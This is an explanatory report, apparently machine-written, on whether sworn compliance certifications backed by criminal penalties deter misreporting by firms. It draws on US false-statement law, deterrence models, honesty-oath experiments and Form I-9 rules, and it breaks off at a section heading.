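# Do sworn compliance statements backed by criminal penalties deter misreporting by regulated firms?

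## What a sworn compliance statement is and when a false one is a crime

Many laws require a firm, or a named officer of the firm, to sign a statement, usually called a certification, that the firm has obeyed the rules. A sworn attestation is a certification that a fact is true or a rule was followed, signed under penalty of perjury or a similar criminal law, which makes it a crime to sign one knowing that it is false. American employers sign one about each new hire's right to work, chief executives of listed companies sign one about the accounts, and phone companies sign one about their efforts to stop illegal automated calls.

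Legislators hope that these statements will deter firms from breaking the rules, or from lying about it, by raising the expected penalty. It is hard to find out whether they do. A legislature can easily add a signature requirement to almost any law without deciding who will check what the signer wrote. Firms also hide their misreporting (telling a regulator or the public something materially untrue or misleading about compliance), so a regulator can count only the lies it catches. Suppose that 1,000 firms sign, 100 of them lie, and inspectors expose one lie in fifty. The inspectors find two liars. They would also find two if only ten firms lied and they exposed one lie in five. A low count of detected lies could therefore mean either that few firms lie or that the regulator rarely checks.

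The figures on phone companies' certifications also don't show how many are false. Since 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, has kept a database in which providers certify what they do about robocalls. The FCC gave 2,411 providers until the end of 2024 to fix deficient filings, according to Mondaq's *FCC Removes Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers from the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025). The FCC (2025) removed 185 providers on August 6, 2025, and over 1,200 others on August 25. A deficient filing isn't necessarily false, because new rules had required providers to revise their old filings, and a filing could become deficient if the provider did nothing. Some of the filings still in the database may also be false, and the removals don't show how many.

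### The parts of an attestation

Attestations differ a good deal in what they are made of, and it helps to take one apart. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a federal body that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. The parties to a deal file a notice, and with it a certification whose contents the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* prescribes. It has six parts that matter:

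- What the signer asserts: that the filing fully complies with the rules, and that it is accurate and complete "in all material respects" about the transaction and the parties.
- Who signs: the chief executive "or other duly authorized designee", so a firm may put forward somebody more junior.
- Who receives it: a federal committee, which brings the statement under federal false-statement law.
- What the signer must have known: for a criminal conviction, that the statement was untrue.
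- What sanction follows: prison or a criminal fine under the general false-statement statute, and separately a civil penalty.
- Who checks: the Committee's own staff, who can use CFIUS subpoena powers to get at documents.

One weak part can make an otherwise strong certification hard to prosecute. The Justice Department wrote a certification into a corporate plea agreement that both the chief executive and the chief compliance officer had to sign, with no option to use a junior designee. Its text describes the certification as a material statement for the purposes of the false-statement statute. But the two officers certify that the compliance program is "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations", as quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, and a prosecutor would have a hard time proving that false. The CFIUS certification is easier to prove false, at least where it covers plain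 facts such as who owns the buyer.

### Perjury, and lying without an oath

Under the U.S. Code's *Perjury generally* (18 U.S.C. § 1621), a person commits perjury by taking an oath before a competent officer and then willfully stating something material that the person does not believe to be true. The maximum prison term is five years. Since 1976, under U.S. Code title 28, § 1746, a signed and dated statement has had the force of an affidavit without an oath before an officer, if it includes words close to "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". A willful lie in such a declaration is also perjury. Prosecutors can charge it even where no law required the signer to swear, according to the Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*. The officer who signs a phone company's robocall certification does so under the FCC's version of this rule, *Unsworn declarations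 under penalty of perjury in lieu of affidavits*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Perjury is awkward to use against firms, though. Under a common-law rule that still applies to § 1621, one witness's uncorroborated word is not enough to prove a statement false, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024). The same overview finds that courts have convicted corporations of perjury "rarely if ever", although in theory the statute covers them.

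The main statute is 18 U.S.C. § 1001, the general false-statement law, which requires no oath. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* lists five elements that the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt: the defendant made a statement or used a document; it was false or fraudulent; it was material; the defendant acted knowingly and willfully; and the matter lay within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. The maximum prison term is again five years, or eight if the offense involves terrorism or certain sex crimes. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. One witness can be enough to prove falsity, and courts have convicted corporations.

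This is why so many "certifications" are criminally enforceable although nobody has sworn anything. Section 1001 covers statements that no rule required and some that never reach the government. In one case cited by the Justice Department, false test reports went to a private company building a nuclear power plant, and the federal interest arose because a federal agency regulated the plant. Even specialists confuse the two crimes. The law firm Dechert's *Measure Twice, Cut Once* describes the plea-agreement certification as made "under penalty of perjury" and then cites § 1001, which is not a perjury statute. The maximum prison term is usually the same for both crimes, so the difference matters mainly for what a prosecutor has to prove.

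Scores of narrower statutes also cover areas such as mine safety documents and Medicare, and some carry heavier penalties. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1350* gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for a willfully false certification of company accounts. Prosecutors have also used an obstruction statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which a federal appeals court applied to knowingly false information on government forms. Jones Day's *Criminal law scholars ask Supreme Court to overturn D.C. Circuit's over-broad interpretation* summarizes a brief in which four criminal law scholars objected that Congress had meant the statute for people who obstruct an investigation or formal proceeding. They worried that people filling in a form would not have fair notice of which crime they risked.

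### Civil and criminal liability for the same signature

One false statement can lead to a civil case, a criminal case, or both. In a civil case, the government generally has to show only that its version is more likely true than not. The required mental state is also usually easier to prove, and sometimes there is none. For example, the CFIUS civil penalty in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) applied to a person who submitted a material misstatement "intentionally or through gross negligence". The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) omitted those words, so a material misstatement was enough by itself for a penalty of up to $250,000. The criminal offense still required knowledge and willfulness.

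Civil penalties are monetary and fall mostly on firms. In a criminal case, prosecutors can charge the firm, the signer or both. Only the signer can go to prison, which is the main reason to have a named person sign the form.

Civil sanctions are not always milder than criminal ones. The law firm Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline* reports a base fine of $10,000 per violation for false or inaccurate data in the robocall database, which a large carrier would hardly notice. But removal from the database leaves a phone company with no business, because other carriers must then refuse its calls (FCC 2024). Removal requires no prosecutor or jury. Any claim that criminal backing deters better than civil backing therefore depends heavily on which civil sanction is meant.

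### Knowing falsity, materiality and the trouble with opinions

Most false-statement crimes require that the signer knew, when signing, that the statement was untrue. Under these laws, a signer who believed the statement in good faith has committed no crime, however wrong or damaging it was. Courts disagree about what the word "willfully" adds to this requirement. Some require only that the defendant deliberately made a statement they knew was false, but the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to also prove that the defendant knew the conduct was in some general way unlawful.

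This rule gives executives a reason not to ask too many questions. To counter that, courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it, a doctrine called willful blindness. A jury must still find that the avoidance was deliberate, and carelessness is not enough. Civil enforcement can cover more conduct. Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes a civil complaint in which the securities regulator accused a chief executive of relying on a director's assurance and certifying company accounts without reading them.

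Materiality is easier to prove than it sounds. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence, or could influence, the body that receives it, even if no official believed the statement or read it. One defendant argued that the sums on his false tax forms were too ludicrous for any agent to believe, but the court held that large sums were, if anything, more likely to get attention. The requirement excludes little beyond trivial errors, and a few statutes omit it.

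Statements that are misleading but true are harder to prosecute. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. When the bank failed and a collector asked for the whole debt, he replied that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which prohibits false statements meant to influence certain financial bodies. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute does not cover misleading but true statements, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his words were false in context. Section 1001 has wider wording ("false, fictitious, or fraudulent") and also punishes concealment, but only where the person had a legal duty to disclose. Lower courts have allowed a narrow literal-truth defense under it. The wording of the form therefore matters, because a material omission can make a statement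 false if the signer certified that the filing was complete, as CFIUS requires, but not if the signer only answered the questions asked.

Opinions are a harder case, and statements about compliance are very often opinions. Omnicare, a pharmaceutical-services company, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. In the civil suit that followed, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact even if it proves wrong, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* explains. The Court also said that an opinion can imply facts about how the speaker formed it and, in the ABA Journal account, is misleading if those facts are untrue. A company that says it believes it is complying, without having asked a lawyer, may therefore be liable. But that part of the ruling rests on a securities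 law that expressly covers misleading omissions, and many criminal statutes have no such clause. To convict someone for an opinion, a prosecutor will normally have to prove that the signer did not hold it.

Forecasts and promises raise the same difficulty. The robocall certification in the Code of Federal Regulations has included a commitment to respond fully and on time to all requests to trace illegal calls. The FCC can remove a provider that later ignores those requests, but the commitment was a lie only if the signer meant to break it, or knew the firm could not keep it, when signing. Vague wording also protects the signer, because a court will not convict someone over an answer if the question was so ambiguous that nobody could say what a false answer would be.

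### Three comparisons

A study of whether sworn statements work has to choose one of several questions. It can compare firms that sign with firms that report the same facts without signing. It can also compare statements backed by criminal penalties with those backed only by civil ones, or statements that somebody checks with those that nobody checks. Checking, or verification, means comparing the statement with evidence the signer does not control, such as an inspection, a measurement or another agency's records.

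Under U.S. federal law, a false statement to the government can be a crime even if nobody certified it. For example, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), § 1001 applies to all information that anyone gives CFIUS in its reviews, certified or not. A signature adds a named person who has vouched for the filing, which makes it easier to prove that someone knew it was false and may make that person more careful. A study that found no effect from signing would show that this addition did nothing, but it wouldn't show whether the threat of prosecution works, because firms face that threat whether or not they sign.

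Comparing checked with unchecked statements can also mislead. More checking uncovers more lies, so the number of detected lies can rise even when firms lie less. The researcher needs a measure of the truth that does not depend on how hard the regulator looked.

Legislators and regulators usually change several things at once, which makes it hard for researchers to measure the effect of each change. The FCC opened its first window for annual recertification on February 1, 2026, with filings due by March 1, and its larger fines for false data took effect on February 5. Months earlier, it had cut well over a thousand providers off from the network. If the 2026 filings turn out more accurate than those of 2024, the yearly signature, the larger fines and the memory of the removals could all have contributed, and researchers could not separate their effects using the filings alone.

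## How signing could deter: the expected penalty and the felt duty to be honest

Requiring a signature could make filings more accurate by raising the penalty that a firm or signer expects for lying, which is deterrence in the strict sense, or by making the signer feel more bound to tell the truth. The difference matters to legislators because if signatures work through the expected penalty, the law needs inspectors and prosecutors, and the wording of the form matters mainly for what they can later prove. A well-worded declaration with no prison term behind it might do almost as well, at very little cost, if signatures work by making people feel a duty to be honest.

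### One calculation for the firm and one for the signer

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gave economists their standard account of deterrence. Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and money on something else. If the offense brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, the test is whether the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its size.

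A false certification involves two such calculations, because the firm and the signer stand to gain and lose different things. The firm misreports if its gain is larger than p × F, where p is the probability that the regulator detects the falsehood and F is the firm's fine. To punish the signer, a prosecutor usually also has to prove that the signer knew of the falsehood. If q is the probability of proving this after detection and S is the personal sanction, the signer goes along when the private gain, g, is larger than p × q × S.

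Suppose a firm would gain $10 million by falsely certifying that it had obeyed a rule. The fine is $20 million, and the regulator detects one such lie in ten. The expected fine of $2 million is too small to deter the firm. But the person who signs would gain only a $0.5 million bonus and would consider a conviction as bad as losing $30 million. If in one detected case in five prosecutors can prove that the signer knew the statement was false, the signer's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $30 million, or $0.6 million. This exceeds the bonus, so the signer refuses, and the firm cannot get the signature it needs.

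A figure of $30 million for S is more plausible than it looks. Becker converted prison into money by adding a prisoner's lost earnings, discounted over time, to the value the prisoner puts on lost freedom and consumption. Prison therefore costs high earners more. A chief executive on $5 million a year would lose close to $25 million in pay alone during a five-year sentence.

To deter this firm with a fine alone, the government would have to raise the fine above $100 million or detect more than half of all lies. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of the economics of pollution control, gives several reasons why very large fines are often impractical. Many statutes cap them, and severe penalties that courts rarely impose can look capricious. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and some large companies have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with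 few assets. Finally, a fine on the firm falls on its shareholders, who may have little control over the employee who fills in the report.

The firm can respond by paying the signer more. An extra $0.2 million would make signing worthwhile, and the firm can afford it out of an expected profit of $8 million. Nobody else can serve the signer's prison sentence, but as Heyes notes, the firm can still compensate the signer for it. However, a special payment to the one person willing to sign would help a prosecutor prove knowledge, and so would raise q. An ordinary bonus for meeting targets is safer for both the firm and the signer.

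In Becker's model, doubling the punishment deters a person indifferent to risk as much as doubling the chance of it. People who like risk respond more to the probability, and people who dislike it respond more to the severity. Becker cited two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the number of offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk. Executives may be more cautious than these offenders. If so, the threat of prison would deter them by more than p × q × S suggests. But the signer in the example has a one-in-fifty chance of being convicted, and some people would treat that as zero.

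### When the signer arranges not to know

The signer in the example refuses only while q, the chance of proving knowledge, is above one in six. If the signer tells staff to send a one-page summary without the test results, and never asks for the rest, q falls to one in twenty. The expected loss is then $0.15 million against a gain of $0.5 million, so the signer signs, even though the fine, the prison term and the number of inspectors have not changed.

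Courts can treat this as willful blindness, but an executive who is too busy to read more than a summary is hard to distinguish from one who prefers not to read more. The doctrine restores deterrence here only if it raises q back above one in six.

A longer prison term is a poor substitute. With q at 0.05, S would have to exceed $100 million before the signer refused. A heavier sanction also makes ignorance more valuable, so the signer will go to more trouble to avoid finding out. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the signer's expected losses by $0.45 million when S is $30 million and by $0.9 million when S is $60 million.

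Heyes had described a similar pattern in a 1993 model of polluting firms. Firms in the model can spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for example by setting up clean dummy areas for inspectors to sample or buying more land to keep remote sensors further from the source. More frequent inspections lead firms to spend more on this, and either more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties can make pollution worse. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because they reduce what a firm gains by hiding. By analogy, requiring signers to personally review specified records might deter misreporting more than a longer prison sentence would. Signers would find it harder to remain ignorant, and a signer who skipped the review but certified having done it would be plainly lying.

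A legislature or regulator can also drop the knowledge requirement for civil penalties, as the current CFIUS rules do for material misstatements. In the example, a personal civil sanction of $6 million that required no proof of knowledge would give the signer the same expected loss of $0.6 million, whether or not they knew the statement was false. But it would also penalize honest signers whose staff had misled them.

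### Making it cheaper to admit a violation

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when a firm that has broken a rule would admit it. A violator who admits the act pays a fixed sum, r. One who says nothing faces an examination with probability p and, if the examiner finds the violation, pays a larger sum, s. A violator who cares only about money admits the act if r is no more than p × s. With a fine of $20 million and a detection rate of one in ten, such a violator would admit the act only if the penalty for doing so were at most $2 million.

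Such a discount need not weaken deterrence of the violation itself. If r equals p × s, a firm that breaks the rule pays $2 million for certain if it confesses and $2 million on average if it does not. The regulator also saves the cost of examining firms that confess. Suppose that 100 firms out of 1,000 have broken the rule, and that the regulator examines a random tenth of those that have not confessed. It examines 100 firms if none confess, but only 90 if all 100 violators do. The saving is larger where violations are more common.

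The same model offers perhaps the best theoretical case for criminal penalties on false statements. Prison burdens society as well as the prisoner. But if violators risk prison only by denying their violations, and that risk is enough to make them confess, nobody goes to prison. The regulator can also achieve the same deterrence while examining fewer firms.

This depends on accurate examinations. Kaplow and Shavell point out that all the guilty confess in the model, so if examiners sometimes find violations that never happened, everyone punished for a false denial is innocent. No real regulator gets so many confessions, but the risk of punishing innocent people is still a reason to keep the knowledge requirement where the sanction is prison, even though it can let signers avoid liability by staying deliberately ignorant.

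Kaplow and Shavell also considered a version of their model with several possible violations, in which the regulator should most often examine the firms that report no violation and least often those that admit the worst one. For certifications, this means auditors should spend most of their time on the forms that report no violations. A regulator that investigates only the firms that disclose a problem gives the others a reason not to disclose theirs.

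Under many certification rules, it is expensive for a firm to admit that it has not complied. A phone company that cannot honestly certify its efforts against robocalls risks losing its place in the FCC's database, and therefore its whole business. If an honest answer would cost a firm $10 million and a lie costs $2 million on average, a criminal penalty must add more than $8 million to the average cost of lying before honesty is less expensive.

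Arun Malik's 1993 model gave less clear-cut results. As Heyes summarizes it, pollution in the model varies by chance, the regulator's measurements are imprecise, and punishing firms costs money. When firms have to report on themselves, the regulator can audit them less often but has to punish them more often. Society may gain or lose, depending partly on how the cost of auditing compares with the cost of punishing.

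Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, tried to explain why so many firms meet pollution limits although the expected penalties are low. They found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking the limits lead more firms to comply. In Heyes's account of the model, a firm has a machine that cleans its emissions, and the machine sometimes comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this has to plug the machine back in, which costs money, so it can save that money by hiding the problem and leaving the machine off.

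Suppose that repairing the machine costs $1 million. The regulator catches one in ten of the firms that hide a failure, and each pays $20 million for the false report, plus the repair and any fine for the failure itself. If there is no fine for the failure, reporting it costs $1 million and hiding it costs $2.1 million on average, so the firm reports it. If the failure also carries a $2 million fine, reporting it costs $3 million and hiding it costs $2.3 million on average, so the firm hides it and leaves the machine off.

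In Livernois and McKenna's model, the regulator can enforce a given level of pollution at the lowest cost by setting the fine for the violation at zero. A firm that pays no fine for a violation may take less care to prevent one, so the idea suits violations that happen mostly by accident. In a similar example from Heyes, tanker captains will not report an oil spill if the penalty is too heavy, so the clean-up will start late.

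These models suggest that a criminal penalty would be most useful if it widened the gap between what a firm faces for admitting a violation and what it faces for lying about one. A heavier penalty for the violation itself, which applies even if the firm confesses, can narrow that gap.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why many violators don't confess in practice. The discount for confessing is often too small, given how unlikely detection is. Some violators underestimate the risk of detection, or know that it is low in their own case. Others don't know they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may be unaware that a chemical it uses is on a list of toxic substances.

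### Why a firm may choose not to look

A firm may be unaware of its violations because it has decided not to look for them. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that corporate criminal liability can encourage this. Under U.S. federal law, a firm is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if managers had forbidden them. Internal audits reduce the fines a firm can expect by deterring employees from committing crimes. But they also increase those expected fines, because they produce reports, emails and witnesses that help the government find the crimes that still occur.

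Suppose that employees of a firm without audits commit ten violations a year, and the government discovers one of them. With audits they commit only six, but the government discovers three because the auditors have left records. If the fine is $1 million per discovered violation, auditing raises the firm's fines by $2 million a year. At $5 million per violation it raises them by $10 million, so a higher fine makes the firm less willing to audit. The result depends on whether audits reduce violations by a larger proportion than they increase the chance that each one is discovered. If audits had cut violations to one a year, and the government had discovered half of those, the firm would have saved money, and higher fines would have encouraged it to audit.

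A signer often has to rely on these same audits to learn whether a certification is true. If the firm skips them, both p and q are likely to be lower. The firm and the signer can therefore each have a reason not to check, even if they never discuss it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to counter this with its Audit Policy, which lowers punitive fines for firms that find violations themselves and promptly disclose and correct them. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations firms disclosed under the policy with those the agency detected through standard enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting. Firms may be disclosing their small violations and concealing the large ones, or the firms that audit themselves may have fewer serious violations to find.

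Disclosure can also be rewarded with a lower chance of inspection. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that American facilities that handle hazardous waste were less likely to be inspected soon after they disclosed violations than facilities that did not disclose. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's advice to examine confessing firms less often than others.

A reduced penalty for the firm may not help the person who signed. According to Angelucci and Han, schemes that reward firms for reporting often also protect the employees involved. Schemes that reward employees for reporting are rare, and they don't deal systematically with the firm's own penalty. A signer who discovers in March that January's certification was false may have little to gain by coming forward if the firm would rather say nothing.

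### Honesty without much of a penalty

Firms obey pollution rules more than the basic model predicts. Heyes reports that Connecticut authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which works out to about $6 for each recorded violation. Yet American firms complied most of the time. Regulators may have encouraged this partly by saving heavier penalties for repeat offenders. Some managers may also dislike lying. When researchers estimate how enforcement affects what firms report, their equations predict some reporting even with no enforcement.

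Threats might reduce honest reporting among people who already report honestly for reasons of their own. The economist Bruno Frey has argued that the harder others try to force people to do something, the less willing they become to do it voluntarily. Friesen and Gangadharan (2013), in *Designing self-reporting regimes to encourage truth telling*, tested this in an experiment. Participants did a production task in which accidents happened. Some had to report their accidents, while others could choose whether to. Many were dishonest, but people reported accidents more often when they had to. Friesen and Gangadharan concluded that the dislike of lying was stronger than any loss of goodwill. When reporting is voluntary, people can hide an accident without lying by saying nothing. A compulsory certification takes that option away from an officer.

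### Signing at the top of the form

For most of the 2010s, the best-known evidence on signatures was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman. They reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. They argued that signing first brings people's moral standards to mind while they can still act on them. Two of their three experiments took place in a laboratory, and the third used data from a car insurer whose customers reported their odometer readings. More miles meant a higher premium, and customers who had signed at the top appeared to report about 10% more driving.

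In 2020 the same five authors and two colleagues published a failed replication. They ran six new studies, including a repeat of an original laboratory experiment with more than 1,200 people, and found that moving the signature made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of customers in the insurance data had odometer readings that differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form, which random assignment should have prevented. In August 2021 the researchers behind the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data. The mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, as computer-generated random numbers would. The journal retracted the paper the next month.

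The failed replication concerned where people sign. It left open whether a signed promise is better than none.

### Twenty-one oaths and no threat

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned a little money by sorting odd and even numbers and then reported their income. The researchers gave 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross as a "tax", and participants kept the rest of their earnings, so they could keep more by underreporting, with no penalty. One group took no oath, and each of the other groups saw one of 21 oath wordings.

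Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, the share of true income that people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average rise over all the oaths was 3.9 points. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for every wording, and these are the ones closest to an official form:

| What the oath added | Average compliance | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
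| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| A statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A reference to the exact income the person was about to report | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect, but the plain promise and the oath that people swore on their honor did not. The most effective oath named the specific figure people were about to report. However, none of the 20 more elaborate oaths did significantly better than the plain one once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons, so it is less certain than the published title suggests that the wording makes the difference. Zickfeld and colleagues also found an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations, whereas a meta-analysis of 124 earlier results had put the average at 0.27,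 or as little as 0.14 after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish successes.

None of the 21 oaths mentions punishment. The closest are one stating that misreporting is forbidden and another calling it a fraudulent way of getting undeserved money. The researchers had considered designs with outside elements such as punishment, but 27 of the 32 who voted chose to leave them out. Some had noticed that the group without an oath would have had no matching version, so the experiment could not have separated the effect of the punishment from that of the oath. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* points out that real oaths often come with penalties, which makes it hard to tell what the promise does by itself. Because the experiment tests the promise alone, it can't show what a threat of prosecution would add.

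Compliance was slightly higher among people who took the oath directly before reporting their income (87.4%) than among those who took it before the sorting task (85.0%). The researchers had decided to treat a gap of that size as too small to matter. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made no significant difference overall.

### Trials on real forms

The US government has tested a signature requirement on firms. Companies that sell to federal agencies under certain long-term contracts report their own sales every quarter and pay a fee of 0.75% on them. In a trial that the White House's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team described in its 2015 annual report, officials added a box at the top of some vendors' online form, requiring the person filling it in to sign that the figures were accurate. The median vendor with the box reported $445 more in sales, and the team estimated that the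 box brought the government an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter.

The fee on $445 is about $3, so most of the extra money must have come from vendors with far larger sales than the median. Chance differences between a few big sellers could account for much of it. The trial also did not test the effect of criminal penalties, because a vendor who knowingly gave the government false sales figures already risked prosecution under § 1001, with or without the box.

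*Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Stewart Kettle and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial in Guatemala, covering 627,242 taxpayers and more than three million returns over four months. The tax authority put short messages in a pop-up window that taxpayers had to clear before filing a return online. One version contained a declaration of honesty and another warned of the penalties for dishonesty. None of the messages changed the average amount of tax that people declared, perhaps because many of them clicked through without reading. The warning did not change the penalties themselves or the chance of an audit, so its failure is weak evidence against deterrence, but it does suggest that printing the penalty on a form achieves little by itself.

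### From online volunteers to corporate officers

One way to apply the oath experiment to an officer is to add the felt duty to the signer's calculation as m, the amount a person would give up to avoid lying on a signed form. The signer goes along with the misreporting only if g is larger than p × q × S plus m. Participants in the experiment earned 49 pence on average, so hiding all of it would have saved a typical person about 17 pence in tax. Without an oath, 69% reported their full income, and with the best oath 82% did. For people who reported in full, m was at least a few pence. The signer who has arranged not to know stands to gain $0.5 million against an expected loss of $0.15 million, and would refuse only if m were more than $0.35 million. The experiment cannot show whether any declaration would make m that large.

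The setting differs in other ways. The participants knew exactly what they had earned, while an officer usually depends on what other people report. Participants could refuse the oath and carry on, as about 2% did, but an officer who refuses to sign may lose the job. The participants also took the oath only once, whereas an officer may sign the same form every year until it becomes routine. Zickfeld and colleagues say that further studies need to establish how long the effect lasts.

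A promise may affect an officer more than it affected the experiment's participants. Appeals to good character and to other people's trust did little in the experiment, and Zickfeld and colleagues suggest this was because participants were anonymous. An officer signs by name, and colleagues and regulators can see the signature. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, a co-author, says in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test employees.

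Deliberate ignorance weakens both the felt duty and the expected penalty. An officer who has avoided the facts may not feel like a liar when signing, so m falls along with q. Officers can avoid that feeling more easily when the form requires a general assurance of compliance than when they must state a particular fact and say who checked it.

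## Employers' sworn checks on the right to work

Jessie Hahn told a congressional committee that American employers made 64.5 million hires in the year to July 2025 (Hahn 2025, *Statement of Jessie Hahn*). Someone at the firm had to sign Form I-9 for almost every one, so it must be one of the most common sworn attestations in the country. Congress created the requirement in the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, which also made it illegal to knowingly hire an unauthorized worker, meaning a foreigner without the right to work in the United States.

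The form concerns one named worker and identifies the person who checked the documents. It should therefore be harder to sign in ignorance than a general assurance of compliance, although the signer swears mainly to how the documents looked.

### What the worker and the employer each swear

The new hire fills out section 1 of the form first, giving a name and date of birth and checking one of four boxes: citizen, noncitizen national, lawful permanent resident, or foreigner with permission to work until a stated date. The new hire then signs under penalty of perjury.

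The employer has three business days from the hire to examine the worker's original documents, according to *Form I-9 Inspection Under Immigration and Nationality Act § 274A* (2026), a fact sheet from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which inspects the forms. A US passport or a green card proves both identity and the right to work. A worker who has neither can show a driver's license for identity and a Social Security card for the right to work. The employer, or a representative such as a personnel clerk, writes down the document numbers and signs section 2 of Form I-9.

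The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment of aliens* requires the employer to attest under penalty of perjury that it has verified, by examining the worker's documents, that the worker is not unauthorized. The statement on the form is weaker. The signer states that they examined the documents, that the documents appear to be genuine and to relate to the worker, and that to the best of their knowledge the worker may work in the United States.

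The employer must then keep the form, on paper or electronically, for three years after the hire or one year after the job ends, whichever is later. It does not send the form to anyone unless ICE serves a notice of inspection.

### Why a convincing forgery leaves the employer's statement true

An employer's sworn statement can be true even when the worker has no right to the job. Suppose a worker shows a forged green card that would fool most people, and the employer examines it, thinks it looks genuine and knows of nothing wrong. Everything the employer signs is true, and only the worker has committed a crime. The U.S. Code requires only that a document "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine", and an employer who has seen a sufficient set of such documents need not ask for another.

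Suppose a second employer has heard that half the crew bought their cards from the same man. The cards still look genuine, so only the part of the sworn statement about what the signer knows could be false. A prosecutor could argue willful blindness, but the employer also risks breaking the law by asking workers for more proof. Hahn, a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center, points out that anti-discrimination law bars employers from demanding more or different documents than the rules require, or from refusing ones that look genuine.

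Jenks (2025), in *Testimony of Rosemary Jenks*, described the same dilemma at the same hearing, although her group wants stricter enforcement and Hahn's opposes it. The rule exists for a good reason, because without it employers could demand extra papers from anybody with an accent. But it also gives the person best placed to spot a forgery a legal reason to stop looking for one.

Jenks blames the 1986 law for a huge increase in the trade in forged documents. If she is right, this is an early example of displacement, in which misconduct, cost or risk moves to another method, person or firm without shrinking. Before 1986 an employer could hire an unauthorized worker openly. Afterwards the worker bought a forged card, and the employer truthfully swore that it looked genuine.

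### From a correctable error to prison

ICE divides mistakes on the form into technical and substantive errors. Technical errors fall under a safe harbor: the employer has at least ten business days to correct them and isn't fined if it does. ICE can fine an employer immediately for a substantive error, though it may issue a warning instead if it expects the employer to comply in future.

PolicyRisk's *Government Raises Prices on Breaking Federal Laws Due to Inflation* lists the civil fines that took effect in January 2025. They still apply because the White House budget office (OMB) canceled the 2026 increase for lack of inflation data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The Justice Department's *Unlawful Employment Of Aliens* gives the penalties for a "pattern or practice" of knowingly hiring unauthorized workers, meaning regular and intentional hiring.

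| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Technical error, corrected in time | None |
| Substantive or uncorrected error | $288 to $2,861 per form |
| Knowingly hiring or keeping an unauthorized worker, first order | $716 to $5,724 per worker |
| The same, second order | $5,724 to $14,308 per worker |
| The same, third or later order | $8,586 to $28,619 per worker |
| Pattern or practice of knowing hires | Up to $3,000 per worker, six months in prison, or both |
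| False attestation or false identity document used for the I-9 | A fine, up to five years in prison, or both |

The last offense is a felony under 18 U.S.C. § 1546(b), which covers workers who use false papers as well as employers who sign false attestations. It is a separate felony, also with a maximum of five years in prison, to hire ten or more workers within twelve months while knowing that they are unauthorized and that someone smuggled them into the country.

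An employer who habitually hires unauthorized workers faces up to six months in prison for the hiring, but up to five years for lying about a single worker on Form I-9. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a gap like this leads violators to confess. But an employer can't use the I-9 to confess, because one who knows an applicant is unauthorized and fills in the form honestly can't legally hire that applicant.

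### The 2026 dispute over missing dates

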